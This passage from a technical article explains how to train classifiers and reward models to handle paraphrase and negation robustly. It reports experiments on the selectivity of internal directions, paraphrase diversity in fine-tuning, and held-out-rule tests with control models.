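| Styles left out | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Question and passive | 1.06–1.43 |
| Casual and technical | 0.81–0.93 |
| Simplified and verbose | 0.60–0.69 |

Selectivity stayed above 1 in every case, so some of the invariance always carried over. Selectivity was lowest for simplified and verbose rewrites, perhaps because removing or adding detail comes closer to changing the meaning. But this ratio reflects both the effect of leaving a style out of training and how difficult the style is. It would be cleaner to compare selectivity on verbose rewrites after training with and without them.

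A second test shows that such ratios can be misleading. Directions learned from paraphrases by the language model Qwen kept only 31 to 71 per cent of their selectivity on paraphrases by another model, Mistral. But they were more selective on Mistral's paraphrases than directions learned from those paraphrases themselves. The ratio was low because their selectivity on Qwen's paraphrases was unusually high.

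These experiments measure internal vectors, not a classifier's predictions, and their definition of a paraphrase would not suit every task. For example, "Was the movie good?" keeps the topic of "The movie was good" but gives no verdict. The averages also hide large differences between types of meaning change. In the four models with separate figures, selectivity was 1.69 to 4.82 for negation but only 0.49 to 0.58 for a changed entity, such as a different person or place. A classifier that used these directions might therefore handle negation well but still confuse names.

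### What the training set needs

Training only on label-preserving edits can reduce over-sensitivity, but it doesn't teach the classifier to change its prediction when the correct label changes. The training set therefore also needs label-changing edits. Chen and colleagues' contrastive loss used antonyms alongside synonyms for the same reason. The two kinds of edit must be mixed so that no single word is enough to predict the label.

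"The movie was good" and "the movie was not bad" are positive, while "the movie was bad" and "the movie was not good" are negative. A classifier that only adds up a weight for each word can't fit all four sentences, because the weight of "not" would have to be negative before "good" and positive before "bad". To fit them all, a classifier has to combine "not" with the word it applies to. If the training set lacks "not bad", a negative weight for "not" fits the other three sentences, and the classifier learns that shortcut.

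The set should also include:

- paraphrases of the edited sentences, such as "the film wasn't any good", so that the classifier is not invariant only around the originals
- harmless lookalikes, such as "the movie was not only good but moving"
- examples from both classes, so that answering "negative" more often does not pay

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained reward models on both kinds of pair. They used a language model to improve or worsen one quality of an answer, such as its accuracy, and trained the reward model to prefer the better version. For invariance, they attached two answers to an unrelated question and trained the reward model to treat them as tied. Neither answer is relevant, so the reward model should not favour one for being longer or better formatted. This training improved average accuracy on a standard benchmark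 by up to 5.4 per cent.

Some labels are necessary even when the effect of every edit is known. For a two-label task, we could, without using any labels, penalise a classifier when it scores paraphrases differently or when its scores for a sentence and its negation don't add up to 1. But a classifier that scores everything 0.5 would avoid both penalties, and so would one that gets every label backwards. Training on ordinary labelled reviews rules out both classifiers.

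The paraphrases have to be varied as well as correct. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-copies teach a model little, while very free paraphrases often change the meaning. In its comparison, Qwen3-8B preserved the meaning 98.7 per cent of the time but scored only 0.48 for diversity, where higher is more varied. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity but preserved the meaning only 64.7 per cent of the time.

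They trained a model to write faithful and difficult paraphrases, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them to answer factual questions. The share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1 to 16.9 per cent. When the paraphrases came from DeepSeek-V3, which had written none of the training data, the share rose from 5.7 to 18.3 per cent. On a second dataset, it rose from 6.1 to 10.6 per cent. The share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell, so the model had become more consistent without learning more facts.

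### Testing with a held-out rule

A classifier can do well on new sentences from a familiar template by learning the template. We can test whether it has learned negation by training it on some forms, such as "not" and "it is false that", and testing it on others, such as "failed to" and "un-". The held-out forms should differ from the training forms in wording and structure, not just in the film or the adjective.

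The test also needs a control, because extra training of any kind can change a model, and a pretrained model may already handle "failed to" correctly. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, the control model was trained for the same number of steps, but only on the original instructions. Its success rate fell by 26.4 percentage points when the instructions were paraphrased, while the model trained on paraphrases showed no measurable loss. Yu and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, so some of its gain may come from training to answer such questions.

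For negation, the pattern of results against the control suggests what the classifier has learned:

| Trained forms | Held-out forms | Lookalikes such as "not only good but moving" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | No better | No worse | It learned the templates |
| Better | Better | Worse | It reverses its answer at any negative word |
| Better | Better | No worse | It learned something general about negation |

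Testing on one held-out form is not enough because results can differ between forms, as they did for passive and verbose rewrites. It is better to leave out each form in turn, retrain, and report the results separately. If a classifier trained without "failed to" does nearly as well on it as one trained with it, the missing examples hardly mattered. If the gap is large, that form belongs in the training set, and the test needs a different unseen form.
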